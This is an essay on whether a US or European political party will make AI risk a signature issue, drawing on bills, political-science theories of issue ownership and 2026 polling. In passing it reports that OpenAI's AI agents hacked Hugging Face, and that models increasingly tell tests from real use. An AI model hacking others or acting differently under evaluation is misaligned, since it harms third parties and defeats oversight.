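# Will a major political party make AI risk a signature issue?

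## What it would mean for a party to adopt AI risk

Most political parties have a few signature issues. Voters associate these issues with the party, its candidates campaign on them across the country, and its leaders use political capital to advance them once in office. Someone who follows little politics can usually name the party that wants lower taxes, or the one that grew out of the movement against nuclear power.

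In 2026 the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence became a possible signature issue for a political party. That summer AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision) from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) that the heads of several leading AI companies backed a slower pace of development in September. Members of Congress from both parties had bills ready or in preparation. Whether a major party in the United States or Europe will go further and make AI risk a signature issue depends first on what the term covers, because debates about AI include many different subjects.

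### Frontier AI and AI risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable of these at a given time.

Developers train a model rather than programming its abilities line by line. During training, the model processes very large amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its internal connections when its output is wrong. Developers then test what the model can do, but the tests don't catch everything. Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Building a leading system from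 scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it.

AI risk is the danger that AI systems cause a catastrophe through misuse, accident or loss of human control. An example of misuse is a group building a biological weapon with a model's help. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. An accident is a failure that nobody intended, and AI agents increase the danger because they leave people less time to step in. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

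People disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a paper from October, finds only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios but still recommends that governments monitor the risk. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. President Trump calls the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A party could adopt the issue whoever is right, because politicians have to decide before the evidence is conclusive. They may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait.

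AI as a political issue is much wider than AI risk. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with Senate Democrats, told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that people worry about their jobs, their privacy, their children's mental well-being and the foundations of democracy. He raised his wish to ban superintelligent AI separately. Others do not separate these issues. Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, expects the 2028 race to depend on how candidates handle the upheaval AI brings. He mentions vetting dangerous models, but most of his essay concerns who will share in the wealth. A party could fight much of that election on taxes and dividends and hardly mention catastrophe.

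As a rough test, a complaint is about AI risk if proof that catastrophe was impossible would settle it. After such a proof, a family beside a data center would still have the noise, a warehouse worker would still fear for their job, a parent would still worry about chatbots, and critics of technology billionaires would still think them too powerful.

### A zoning vote and a limit on training

Data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI, show this difference. In early July 2026, commissioners in Douglas County, Georgia, voted four to one against a proposed data center (95.5 WSB, *Douglas County commissioners deny permit for proposed data center*, 2026). It would have had 4.4 million square feet of buildings on more than 700 acres. Opponents brought props to the hearing and played recordings of data center noise (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Douglas County leaders just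 killed a massive data center project*). They feared for the environment and the value of their homes, and one complained that the county already had 11 data centers. Supporters pointed to a projected 200 to 300 permanent jobs. The commissioner for the district voted no but warned that the county needed money for its roads.

This argument is about the buildings, and it would have been much the same if the computers had been there to stream films. Douglas County was not unusual. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy as the reasons Ohioans voted for local restrictions that November.

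Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House the next day. The House version applies to AI systems above a size limit, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that limit in a little under twelve days.

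Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the limit, and companies could not deploy those they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would also permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", which it defines both as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks and as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders's reason for the bill, given in an Associated Press interview, is that a system smarter than human beings "could act independently of human control" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). This risk does not depend on where data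 centers are built or whose water they use.

Training size is convenient to regulate because officials can count operations before anyone knows what the finished system can do. It is also a crude measure. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from work done after initial training and from extra computing power during use. The House bill partly addresses this by extending the pause to fine-tuning and having the head of the new department adjust the limit every year.

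The two measures would also have different effects. A county that refuses a data center protects its own residents, but the developer can build elsewhere, and a model trained there is no safer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban on data centers, cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as a sign of where such investment may go. A limit on training would do little for people who already live beside a data center, because the data center could keep running permitted models at the same volume.

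Politicians can hold both positions, as Sanders does when, according to the Cato Institute, he cites the local votes as grounds for a nationwide ban on data centers. Single bills can also mix the two, so a politician's record on AI needs to be sorted provision by provision. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory government testing for any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the limit in the House bill. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, in Biometric Update, lists the "adverse AI incidents" the tests would look for, which include loss of control and weaponization by foreign adversaries, but also erosion of civil liberties and of competition.

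### Five tests of a signature issue

A party can talk about AI risk a good deal without adopting it. Five kinds of public evidence would show the difference.

The most formal sign of adoption is a place in the party's platform or manifesto, the document that sets out its program before an election. A pledge that names the danger and a remedy, such as compulsory testing of frontier models before release, would count. A sentence on safety in a chapter on innovation would prove little, because these documents are long and drafters include something for almost everyone.

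Campaign advertising and leaders' speeches are good evidence of a party's priorities, since airtime is scarce and parties use it for what they think will win votes. The relevant measures are how much of it goes to AI risk compared with prices, health care or immigration, and whether candidates raise AI risk all over the country. An advertisement about data centers and electricity bills counts as attention to AI in general, not to AI risk, however often the candidate says "AI" in it.

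Voters' trust is another sign that a party has adopted an issue. When pollsters ask which party would handle a signature issue better, the same party leads from one election to the next. A popular party tends to lead on most issues, so its lead on AI risk has to be larger than its usual lead to count as evidence. Pollsters also have to ask explicitly about catastrophe or loss of control, because people who hear a question about "AI" may think of their jobs or their children.

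A party that has adopted an issue also votes together on it in the legislature, including the members for whom the vote is awkward. In June 2026 the Democrats were divided over AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described two paths, compromise with Republicans or sweeping regulation, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. But unity is weak evidence of adoption if the other party votes the same way. The Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. If Congress passed such a bill almost unanimously, AI risk would not be a signature issue for either party, though the country might be safer.

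The last test is whether a party will give up donors, economic growth, time on the legislative calendar or the goodwill of its own senior members for the commitment. A pause on frontier training would be a large sacrifice, since critics warn that it would weaken the United States against its competitors. Even small steps require some sacrifice. WFTV reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked the two candidates for majority leader in November 2026 to set up a select committee on AI. One of the two, Chris Van Hollen, liked the idea. Ron Wyden, about to become chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first, and Sanders, who expected to lead a committee himself, did not immediately endorse it. Wyden and Sanders may have had good reasons, but a new committee would also have taken work away from the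 existing ones.

A party's votes and what it gives up for AI risk are the best evidence that it has adopted the issue. A party that keeps voting for action on an issue after losing donors over it has shown that it is committed. Speeches are weaker evidence because a party can quickly add a theme to them and drop it after one bad election.

### How parties commit themselves

American parties find it hard to commit to a position. Their national conventions adopt platforms only in presidential election years, so the next regular ones are due in 2028. Axios, in *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA*, names one partial exception, the Contract with America, a list of promises Republicans ran on in the 1994 House midterms. Members of Congress do not have to follow the platforms, and in 2020 the Republicans reused their 2016 platform instead of writing a new one.

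Party leaders also have little say over who runs under the party's name. Voters choose the candidates in primary elections, so somebody who rejects the leadership's view of AI can still win a primary and sit in Congress as a Democrat or Republican. A party's apparent position is often just a collection of its members' individual proposals. In August 2026, Axios found that Democrats were making one-off AI proposals, usually from the left of the party, that the rest of the party had not taken up. The presidential nominee comes closest to speaking for the whole party, so it matters that possible 2028 candidates, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, rushed out AI plans that September.

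European parties have firmer means of committing to an issue, though these vary by country. A British party fights a general election on a manifesto that its leadership controls. It can refuse to let someone stand as its candidate, and its whips, the members of parliament who manage voting, can discipline rebels. If the party wins a majority, opponents and journalists hold the government to its manifesto, and by convention the unelected House of Lords does not block bills that the manifesto promised. In Germany or the Netherlands, where one party seldom wins a majority alone, parties publish detailed election programs and then bargain over a coalition agreement. A pledge that survives the bargaining is a serious commitment, and a party that gave up its AI risk pledge in the first week of talks would not have made AI risk a signature issue.

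The same evidence therefore carries different weight in Europe and the United States. Members of a European parliamentary party routinely vote together, so the better evidence is what the party promised in its manifesto and what it refused to give up in government. In the United States, observers can learn a lot from a united vote on a contested bill but little from the party's platform.

In early December 2026 the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress and were preparing to take over in January. They planned a large number of bills on AI systems and data centers, AsiaOne reported in *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, had promised to make AI a top priority and said it endangered national security, workers and consumers. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat from Arizona,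 wanted a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence to be at the top of the agenda on the first day. The bill that would do this had been sent to committee in both chambers but had not advanced. Trump, who could veto anything Congress passed, encouraged "self-policing" by the companies, whose chiefs had signed a voluntary accord with him in September, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His party did not fully support him. Ted Cruz, the Republican who still chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on "catastrophic risk" in the next Congress.

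## How parties come to own issues

Cruz hopes for common ground on "catastrophic risk," but a party would have difficulty making the issue its own because no politician favors catastrophe. For more than sixty years, political scientists have studied how voters come to trust one party on a goal that both parties share, and how politicians bring neglected subjects into politics. Their studies concern taxes, race and the European Union, not AI, so applying them to AI risk is inference.

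### Shared goals and divisive ones

In the 1950s the economist Anthony Downs modeled an election as a contest along a line from left to right. Each voter votes for the nearest party, and the parties move along the line to win more votes. In 1963 the political scientist Donald Stokes objected that many issues have no such line. On a position issue, such as abortion, voters want different outcomes, and a party that moves toward some voters moves away from others. On a valence issue, such as corruption, nearly everyone wants the same outcome, so the parties can only argue over who will deliver it.

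Egan, in *Partisan Priorities*, gives stricter criteria for what he calls consensus issues. Americans of every ideology have to hold the federal government responsible for the goal and want federal money spent on it. Health care, education and crime qualify, as do taxes if a tax cut counts as spending, but guns and gay rights do not. Egan argues that a party can clearly improve its reputation with the whole electorate only on consensus issues.

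AI risk is a valence issue until somebody proposes a remedy, because almost all voters would like AI not to cause a catastrophe. They can disagree about remedies such as Casar's freeze on training, and anyone who agrees with Trump that the danger is a hoax sees nothing to fix. Stokes's distinction suggests that a party would gain most by promising safety and backing the promise with a modest measure, such as compulsory testing. If it campaigned for a pause, some voters who shared its fears would still vote against the party.

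### Being known for an issue

The British scholars Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie introduced the idea of issue ownership in 1983. They argued that parties mostly talk about different issues rather than debate each other. Each emphasizes the issues on which it has a good reputation and plays down those that favor its rival. Petrocik (1996) built a theory of voting on this idea in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*. A voter may believe that Republicans are better on taxes and Democrats are better on health care. If the last month of the campaign is about taxes, she becomes more likely to vote Republican, even though her views of the parties haven't changed.

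Petrocik tested the theory on the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. He compared news reports of the campaigns with the problems voters called important and with how people voted. Candidates emphasized different problems, and election results followed voters' concerns. Those concerns also influenced individual votes, even after accounting for standard predictors such as party loyalty.

His case study was 1980, when Jimmy Carter ran for re-election with inflation in double digits while Iran held American diplomats hostage. Both were bad subjects for a sitting president, whichever party had the better reputation on them beforehand. A separate study of that election, *Citizens' Evaluations of 1980 Presidential Candidates*, set five conditions for concluding that the campaigns' strategies had influenced what voters liked and disliked about Carter and Ronald Reagan, and found that the survey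 data met all five. *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* (Petrocik et al., 2003) treats the economy and the country's standing abroad as performance issues, which neither party owns automatically. Events decide which candidate can claim credit or assign blame for them.

On this theory, neither American party should want to talk much about AI risk yet, because neither has a long record on it and both have stronger issues to campaign on. A disaster could quickly make AI risk a performance issue, and voters would probably blame the president's party. The other party's advantage might not last, because voters could blame it too if a model failed while it held the presidency.

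Petrocik's idea of ownership combines voters' association of a party with an issue and their trust in that party to handle it. Surveys had usually measured only the trust. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch measured both around the 2009 elections in Belgium in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership* (2012). They asked people which party they spontaneously thought of for an issue, telling them it need not be the party whose position they found most convincing. They also asked people to rate how suitable each party was to deal with the issue, from 0 to 10. In an online panel of 6,624 Flemish voters, 95 percent linked the environment with the Greens, but only 59 percent gave the Greens the highest rating on it, alone or tied. The panel was not representative of Flanders, but 87 percent made the same link in a separate representative survey.

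Voters in the panel were more likely to choose a party they considered competent on an issue, even if the issue mattered little to them. Being associated with an issue helped a party only among voters who thought the issue was important, and on average by no more than a few percentage points. The competence ratings are harder to interpret because they correlated strongly with how much people liked a party's ideas in general, so a respondent may call the Greens competent just because they already support the party.

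Once voters associate an issue with a party, its rivals have trouble taking it away. Tresch, Lefevere and Walgrave (2015), in *Steal me if you can!*, showed Belgians campaign messages in an online experiment and found that parties could not steal issues that people associated with another party. Parties could briefly strengthen their hold on their own issues if that hold was not already very strong. One experiment cannot show what ten years of campaigning would do. Individual voters also change their minds more than the word "ownership" suggests. *The (in)stability of voters’ perceptions of competence and associative issue ownership* cites several studies in which people's judgments changed in response to campaign news.

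If American voters do not yet link AI risk with either party, the first party to talk about it persistently would not have to take the issue from the other. Sanders and his allies might create the link for the Democrats even if the party's leadership did not want it. But the link would bring in few votes until many more people thought AI risk was important. Voters could also come to link the party with data centers instead of AI risk.

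### Priorities before results

Egan tested three possible explanations for these reputations. Voters might like the owner's policies, the owner might get better results, or it might make the issue a higher priority. He checked these against records of laws and budgets and against four decades of polls, in which pollsters had asked more than 6,000 times which party would better handle some issue.

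Issue ownership matched the parties' priorities. Each party's supporters, from its elites to its ordinary voters, consistently ranked the issues it owned above others, and when in power, the party passed major laws and spent federal money on them. Popular policies did not explain ownership. In recent decades, the typical voter agreed more often with Republicans on jobs policy, which Democrats owned, and with Democrats on foreign policy, which Republicans owned. Results did not explain ownership either. National conditions on an issue did not detectably improve when its owner was in power, and most people followed the statistics too loosely to give credit or blame.

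Taxes are Egan's best example. In 1977 two Republicans in Congress, William Roth and Jack Kemp, proposed cutting income tax rates by about 30 percent, but their bill had little chance of passing. In 1978 California voters approved Proposition 13, a strict limit on property taxes championed by Howard Jarvis, an activist who had worked with state Republicans for a decade. By 1981 the Roth and Kemp proposal was the centerpiece of Reagan's tax cuts. George H. W. Bush agreed to tax increases in 1990 and lost the presidency two years later. From then until 2012 no Republican in Congress voted for a broad-based tax increase. Bill Clinton's attempts to cut taxes for families and the working poor did little to weaken the Republicans' reputation on taxes.

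By Egan's finding, a party that wanted to own AI risk would have to keep legislating and spending on it across several terms, while its rival put other things first. As long as Trump can veto their bills, the Democrats can show their priorities mainly through what they bring to a vote and what they refuse to give up in negotiations. Issue ownership took decades to develop in Egan's examples, whereas AI companies release new frontier models every few months.

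Egan (2013), in the chapter *How Issue Ownership Distorts American Politics*, notes that parties gain votes in national elections when the issues they own carry more weight with voters. But Egan finds that lawmakers respond less to public opinion on those issues, because the party's activists are especially rigid about them. For example, in a CNN survey in April 2012, 72 percent of Americans wanted people with incomes of $1 million or more to pay at least 30 percent in tax, and the Republicans would not consider it. A party that owned AI risk might likewise keep defending a pause on AI training after the evidence or public opinion had turned against it.

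Activists played a large part in the tax story. In 2012 Kathleen Bawn and five co-authors put such people at the center of a general theory of American parties. They described a party as a coalition of organized groups and activists, or policy demanders, who use nominations to choose candidates loyal to their agenda. In their account, most voters pay too little attention to notice, so the groups have considerable freedom until a nominee looks extreme enough to lose. On this theory, general worry about AI matters little. A party adopts AI risk as an issue when an organized group cares enough to base its support in primaries on it, and when the groups already in the coalition will tolerate it. Unions and environmental groups have their own quarrels with AI companies. They could support a bill on frontier models, but might lose interest if passing it required agreeing to faster approval for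 data centers.

### Losing parties and new issues

Egan found that the parties mostly own the same issues as they did in the 1970s. In a 1989 book on race in American politics, Edward Carmines and James Stimson set out to explain how new issues enter party competition. They called the process issue evolution and compared it to natural selection, because rival politicians promote many issues and few of those issues survive. A party that keeps losing on the existing issues has the strongest reason to try a new one, preferably one that divides the winning party.

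Race divided the Democrats in the 1960s. President Kennedy tried to play the issue down, but the civil rights movement kept up the pressure until the party sponsored the Civil Rights Act. This angered many southern voters and made them open to switching parties. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, used race to appeal to them. Van de Wardt, de Vries and Hobolt (2014), in *Exploiting the cracks*, quote Carmines and Stimson, who judged that this was a "gamble by a politician who could already anticipate defeat" and probably did the Republicans of the time more harm than good.

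The losing party is easy to identify in a two-party system, but where coalitions govern, a party that loses an election may still join the cabinet. Hobolt and de Vries (2015), in *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition*, therefore count three ways of losing: never having governed, having lost votes at the last election, and standing far from the average party on the left-right scale. They call a party an issue entrepreneur if it promotes a neglected issue and takes a position on it far from the mainstream.

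They tested the idea on European integration, using expert surveys of 160 parties in 14 countries between 1984 and 2006. They scored each party by multiplying the importance it gave the issue by how much more skeptical of the EU it was than the average party, so a party that stressed Europe but held the average view scored zero. All three kinds of losing were associated with higher scores. Parties that had never governed scored clearly higher than parties in office, while opposition parties that had governed before did not differ from those in office. Parties also scored higher when their view of the EU was close to the average voter's. Losing parties held back, however, if they were internally divided on Europe. The strategy seems to work, since De Vries and Hobolt (2012), in *When dimensions collide*, found that issue entrepreneurs did better at elections.

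This suggests that the first party in Europe to campaign on AI risk will be a small one that has never governed. It would need a position the other parties reject, such as a halt to frontier training, because every party says that AI should be safe. De Vries and Hobolt (2020), in *Challenger Parties and Populism*, add that successful newcomers combine new issues with attacks on the establishment. An AI risk party could easily attack technology billionaires and the ministers who court them. Small parties seldom succeed in the United States, so a politician who builds a following inside a major party, as Sanders has, is more likely to champion the issue there.

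Van de Wardt and colleagues describe a wedge issue, one that divides a rival, as an issue that fits badly on the left-right scale and can split a governing party or coalition. They used the same surveys, extended to 2010 and 215 parties, to see which parties emphasized Europe more when governing parties were divided over it. For each extra point of division within governing parties, on a scale from 0 to 6, parties that had never governed raised the importance they gave to Europe by 0.2 on a four-point scale. For opposition parties that had governed before, the rise was 0.06, and it disappeared in some versions of the analysis. The researchers argue that these parties are more cautious because they need future coalition partners. They also found that disagreements between coalition partners, unlike divisions within a single party, made no difference.

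When the governing parties were united, parties that had never governed said less about Europe than the governing parties did, which suggests that they raised the issue for tactical reasons rather than out of conviction. A party might likewise take up AI risk while a rival is divided over it, then drop it once the rival settles its differences. However, both studies examine a single issue and rely largely on the same expert surveys, and Hobolt and de Vries leave applying their model to other issues to future research.

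AI risk fits the description of a wedge issue well. Sanders and Hawley both want limits on AI companies, though they agree on little else. Trump dismisses the danger, while Cruz and Obernolte take it seriously enough to discuss legislation. American parties also do not have to worry about offending a future coalition partner, so Democrats who want to split the Republicans have less reason to hold back than a Dutch or German opposition party.

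### Ignoring, copying and following the news

When a small party has some success with a new issue, the large ones have to respond. In a 2005 article, Bonnie Meguid distinguished three responses to niche parties, which campaign on a few issues outside the usual economic divide. A large party can say nothing about the issue, copy the niche party's position, or oppose it. Among green and radical right parties in Western Europe, she found that niche parties tended to lose votes when large parties stayed silent or copied them. Opposition tended to help niche parties, because a public fight keeps attention on the issue and confirms the niche party as its owner. A large party may therefore choose to oppose a niche party that takes most of its votes from a rival.

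For AI risk, this implies that large parties will stay silent for a long time, then suddenly copy a newcomer once it starts to take votes. A center-right party might also attack an AI risk party loudly in the hope of weakening the center-left. But copying only works if voters believe the copy, and Tresch and colleagues found that voters did not transfer an issue from one party to another. Both findings may be right if the outcome depends on timing. A newcomer would have a weak reputation on frontier AI in its first campaign and a strong one ten years later, so a large party that copied its pledge early would have a better chance of being believed.

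News coverage can make politicians talk about an issue without any rival forcing them to. In 1994, Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar used experiments to compare advertising on whatever is in the news, a strategy called riding the wave, with advertising on the issues a candidate's party owns. According to Egan, some later studies of campaigns show parties emphasizing different issues, as ownership theory predicts, while others show candidates converging on what voters care about.

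After an event like the Hugging Face hack, candidates in both parties who campaign on whatever is in the news would talk about AI risk until the coverage stopped. Candidates who keep to issues their party already owns would use the hack to argue about those issues, so a Democrat might talk about corporate power and a Republican about national security. Voters would hear a lot about AI either way, but neither party would build the long record that ownership requires.

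### When both parties are divided

The theories conflict most sharply over a party that is out of power and divided. Under the wedge theory, the Democrats should raise AI risk, because a Republican holds the White House and his party is divided on it. Hobolt and de Vries would expect the Democrats to avoid it, since they are split too. Van de Wardt and colleagues also found that parties said less about Europe when they were divided on it. A party in this position can look for a part of the issue that its members agree on. For the Democrats, that might be compulsory testing, or electricity bills and the wealth of the AI companies. Those complaints could also hurt Republicans, without forcing Democrats to vote on a pause.

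Owning an issue also conflicts with using it as a wedge. To own AI risk in Egan's sense, a party needs voters of all kinds to share the goal, so it should keep its remedies modest. A wedge against Republicans has to be a proposal that some of them will support and others strongly oppose. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might divide them that way, but it would also turn a shared goal into a dispute over prison sentences and limits on training.

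The election of November 2026 changed the incentives again. In Carmines and Stimson's account, losers have a reason to look for new issues, while Hobolt and de Vries expect winners to keep promoting the issues that brought them success. The Democrats won after making data centers and the AI industry prominent targets. If they follow that pattern, they will attack the same targets in 2028 and leave catastrophic AI risk to politicians who need a new issue. These could include a long-shot candidate in the Democratic presidential primary or a Republican who wants to break with Trump.

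## What voters want and which party they trust

In 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too quickly, and large majorities of both parties' supporters wanted the government to keep it under human control. But very few called AI the country's most important problem. When pollsters let people say they trusted neither party on AI, more chose that answer than chose either party.

### Democrats become the more worried party

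Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan pollster, has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. They can say they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited. Each party includes independents who lean toward it.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
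|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until 2024, at first by 14 points. In June 2026 Democrats were more worried by 7 points. Concern in the country as a whole has hardly changed since 2023, so the rise among Democrats has mostly offset the fall among Republicans. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Views in the rest of each party did not change significantly.

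Committed partisans probably take their view of AI partly from the president. Republicans worried more while Joe Biden was in office. Democrats were equally worried by 2025, when Donald Trump returned and embraced the industry, and more worried a year later. Company reputations fit this explanation. Axios reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's score in an annual Harris Poll was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with 1 point in 2024. The gap was only 1 point for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pew figures in The Washington Times (2026) also show that 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36 percent of Democrats.

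If this explanation is right, some of the Democratic demand for limits on AI comes from opposition to Trump and could shrink under a Democratic president. Opposition to Trump can't explain all of it, because young people lean Democratic and have their own reasons to worry. In the Harris survey, 42 percent of Generation Z expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, a higher share than in any older generation.

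Opinions also change quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 47 percent of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 48 percent unfavorably in September. In early October the figures were 54 and 39 percent. Between the two polls, Trump met AI executives and signed an order renaming the technology "Super Intelligence", but 59 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the order. Navigator interviews about 1,000 people per poll, so part of the swing may be due to chance.

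### Control, jobs and data centers

Pew's question is about AI as an issue, not AI risk, so somebody who is "more concerned than excited" may be worried about chatbots doing their child's homework. A poll in late September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, was more relevant to AI risk. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

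About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. About as many said the same about protecting workers. People could call every goal important, so the poll does not show which they would choose if a bill served only one. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part, told the Associated Press (carried by KSAT) that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the robots in the *Terminator* films and said that people relate to them. A candidate who wanted his vote would do better to talk about self-driving trucks than about human control of AI, even though his poll answers would count as support for human control.

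Other polls asked more directly about AI risk. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage its potential risks to the country, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose carefully (Balara, 2025). This is better evidence than a list of important goals, because the question mentioned something the country might lose. The voters did not agree on who should regulate AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October 2026 that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Probably few of them had studied the definitions in bills like Sanders and Casar's, so their answers show unease more than support for a particular ban.

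People worry about the misuse of AI as much as about machines acting on their own. In a Navigator Research poll on a range of possible harms, the most common concern was bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks, at 75 percent, followed by fake content that makes it hard to tell what is true, at 72 percent. A cyberattack can be anything from a stolen password to a national blackout, so only some of the 75 percent were worried about a catastrophe.

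Jobs and data centers divide the parties more than human control of AI does. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a probability-based panel of 1,330 adults in February and March. It found that 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area and 21 percent supported them, with most of the rest neutral. Opposition was 57 percent among Democrats and 38 percent among Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to be very or somewhat worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, at 37 percent compared with 21 percent of Republicans.

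Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in expecting AI to reduce jobs across the economy. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 70 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Two years later, 68 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats thought so.

Human control therefore looks more like one of Egan's consensus issues than jobs or data centers do, since voters in both parties want the government to pursue it. They may still disagree about how. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September 2026 that 64 percent of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI, but people who want regulation may still oppose a freeze on training.

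### Worried, but about other things first

People can tell a pollster they are concerned about AI without saying how much it matters to them compared with other issues. To measure salience, pollsters ask people to name a single problem or to choose from a list of issues that includes AI.

Gallup (2026) asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In its *Most Important Problem* tables, which run to September 2026, 26 percent of respondents named the government and 17 percent named the cost of living. One percent or less named the advancement of computers and technology, the category closest to AI.

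*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half of them said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues that they said they cared about, even though the list reminded them that AI was an option. The poll was for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had tried to keep out of Congress. His organization presumably wanted AI to rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

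An earlier survey had similar results. Navigator Research's *Navigator Update* (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters that December which issues Trump and the Republicans in Congress were most focused on, and 7 percent put AI among the top five. The survey also compared these answers with voters' own priorities and found no gap on AI, so only about 7 percent wanted it to be a top-five issue.

Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81 percent of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters did not have to rank that plan against one for health care or rent, so the question measures concern, even though it sounds like a measure of salience. It also combined regulation with jobs, so people who cared only about jobs would have called the plan important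 too.

Gallup's figure probably understates how much voters care about AI. A worker who expects to lose their job to AI may answer "jobs", and someone alarmed by the Hugging Face hack may answer "cybersecurity". But these voters would not be asking for a party that campaigns on AI risk either, and a candidate could win them over without mentioning frontier models. In September 2026, many voters worried about AI risk but few ranked it first, though a disaster could make it more important to them.

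### What a party could gain

Even an issue with low salience may be worth raising if it pleases a party's supporters and attracts other voters. *Issue Yield* (De Sio and Weber 2014) combines these two aims in an index based on three shares of the electorate: those who support the party (*p*), those who support a policy (*i*), and those who support both (*f*).

issue yield = (f − ip) / (p(1 − i)) + (i − p) / (1 − p)

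The first part measures how united the party is behind the policy. If the party's supporters were as likely as everyone else to support the policy, the share of people supporting both the party and the policy would be *i* times *p*. The formula subtracts this from the actual share and divides the result by the largest possible difference, so the first part equals 1 when every supporter of the party backs the policy. It is negative when the party's supporters are less likely than the public to back the policy.

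The second part measures the room for growth. It is support for the policy minus support for the party, divided by the share of the electorate the party has yet to win. It is negative when the policy is less popular than the party.

The AP-NORC answers on pace can serve as an example, assuming that "too quickly" counts as support for slowing AI down and that each party has the support of 45 percent of the electorate. For the Democrats, *f* is 0.45 × 0.76, or 0.342. The share expected by chance is 0.64 × 0.45, or 0.288. Dividing the surplus of 0.054 by 0.45 × 0.36 gives 0.33. Adding the second part, which is 0.19 divided by 0.55, or 0.35, gives the Democrats a yield of about 0.68.

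The second part is the same for Republicans. But the Republican figure of 54 percent is below the national figure, so their *f* is 0.243 and their first part is −0.28. Their yield is about 0.07.

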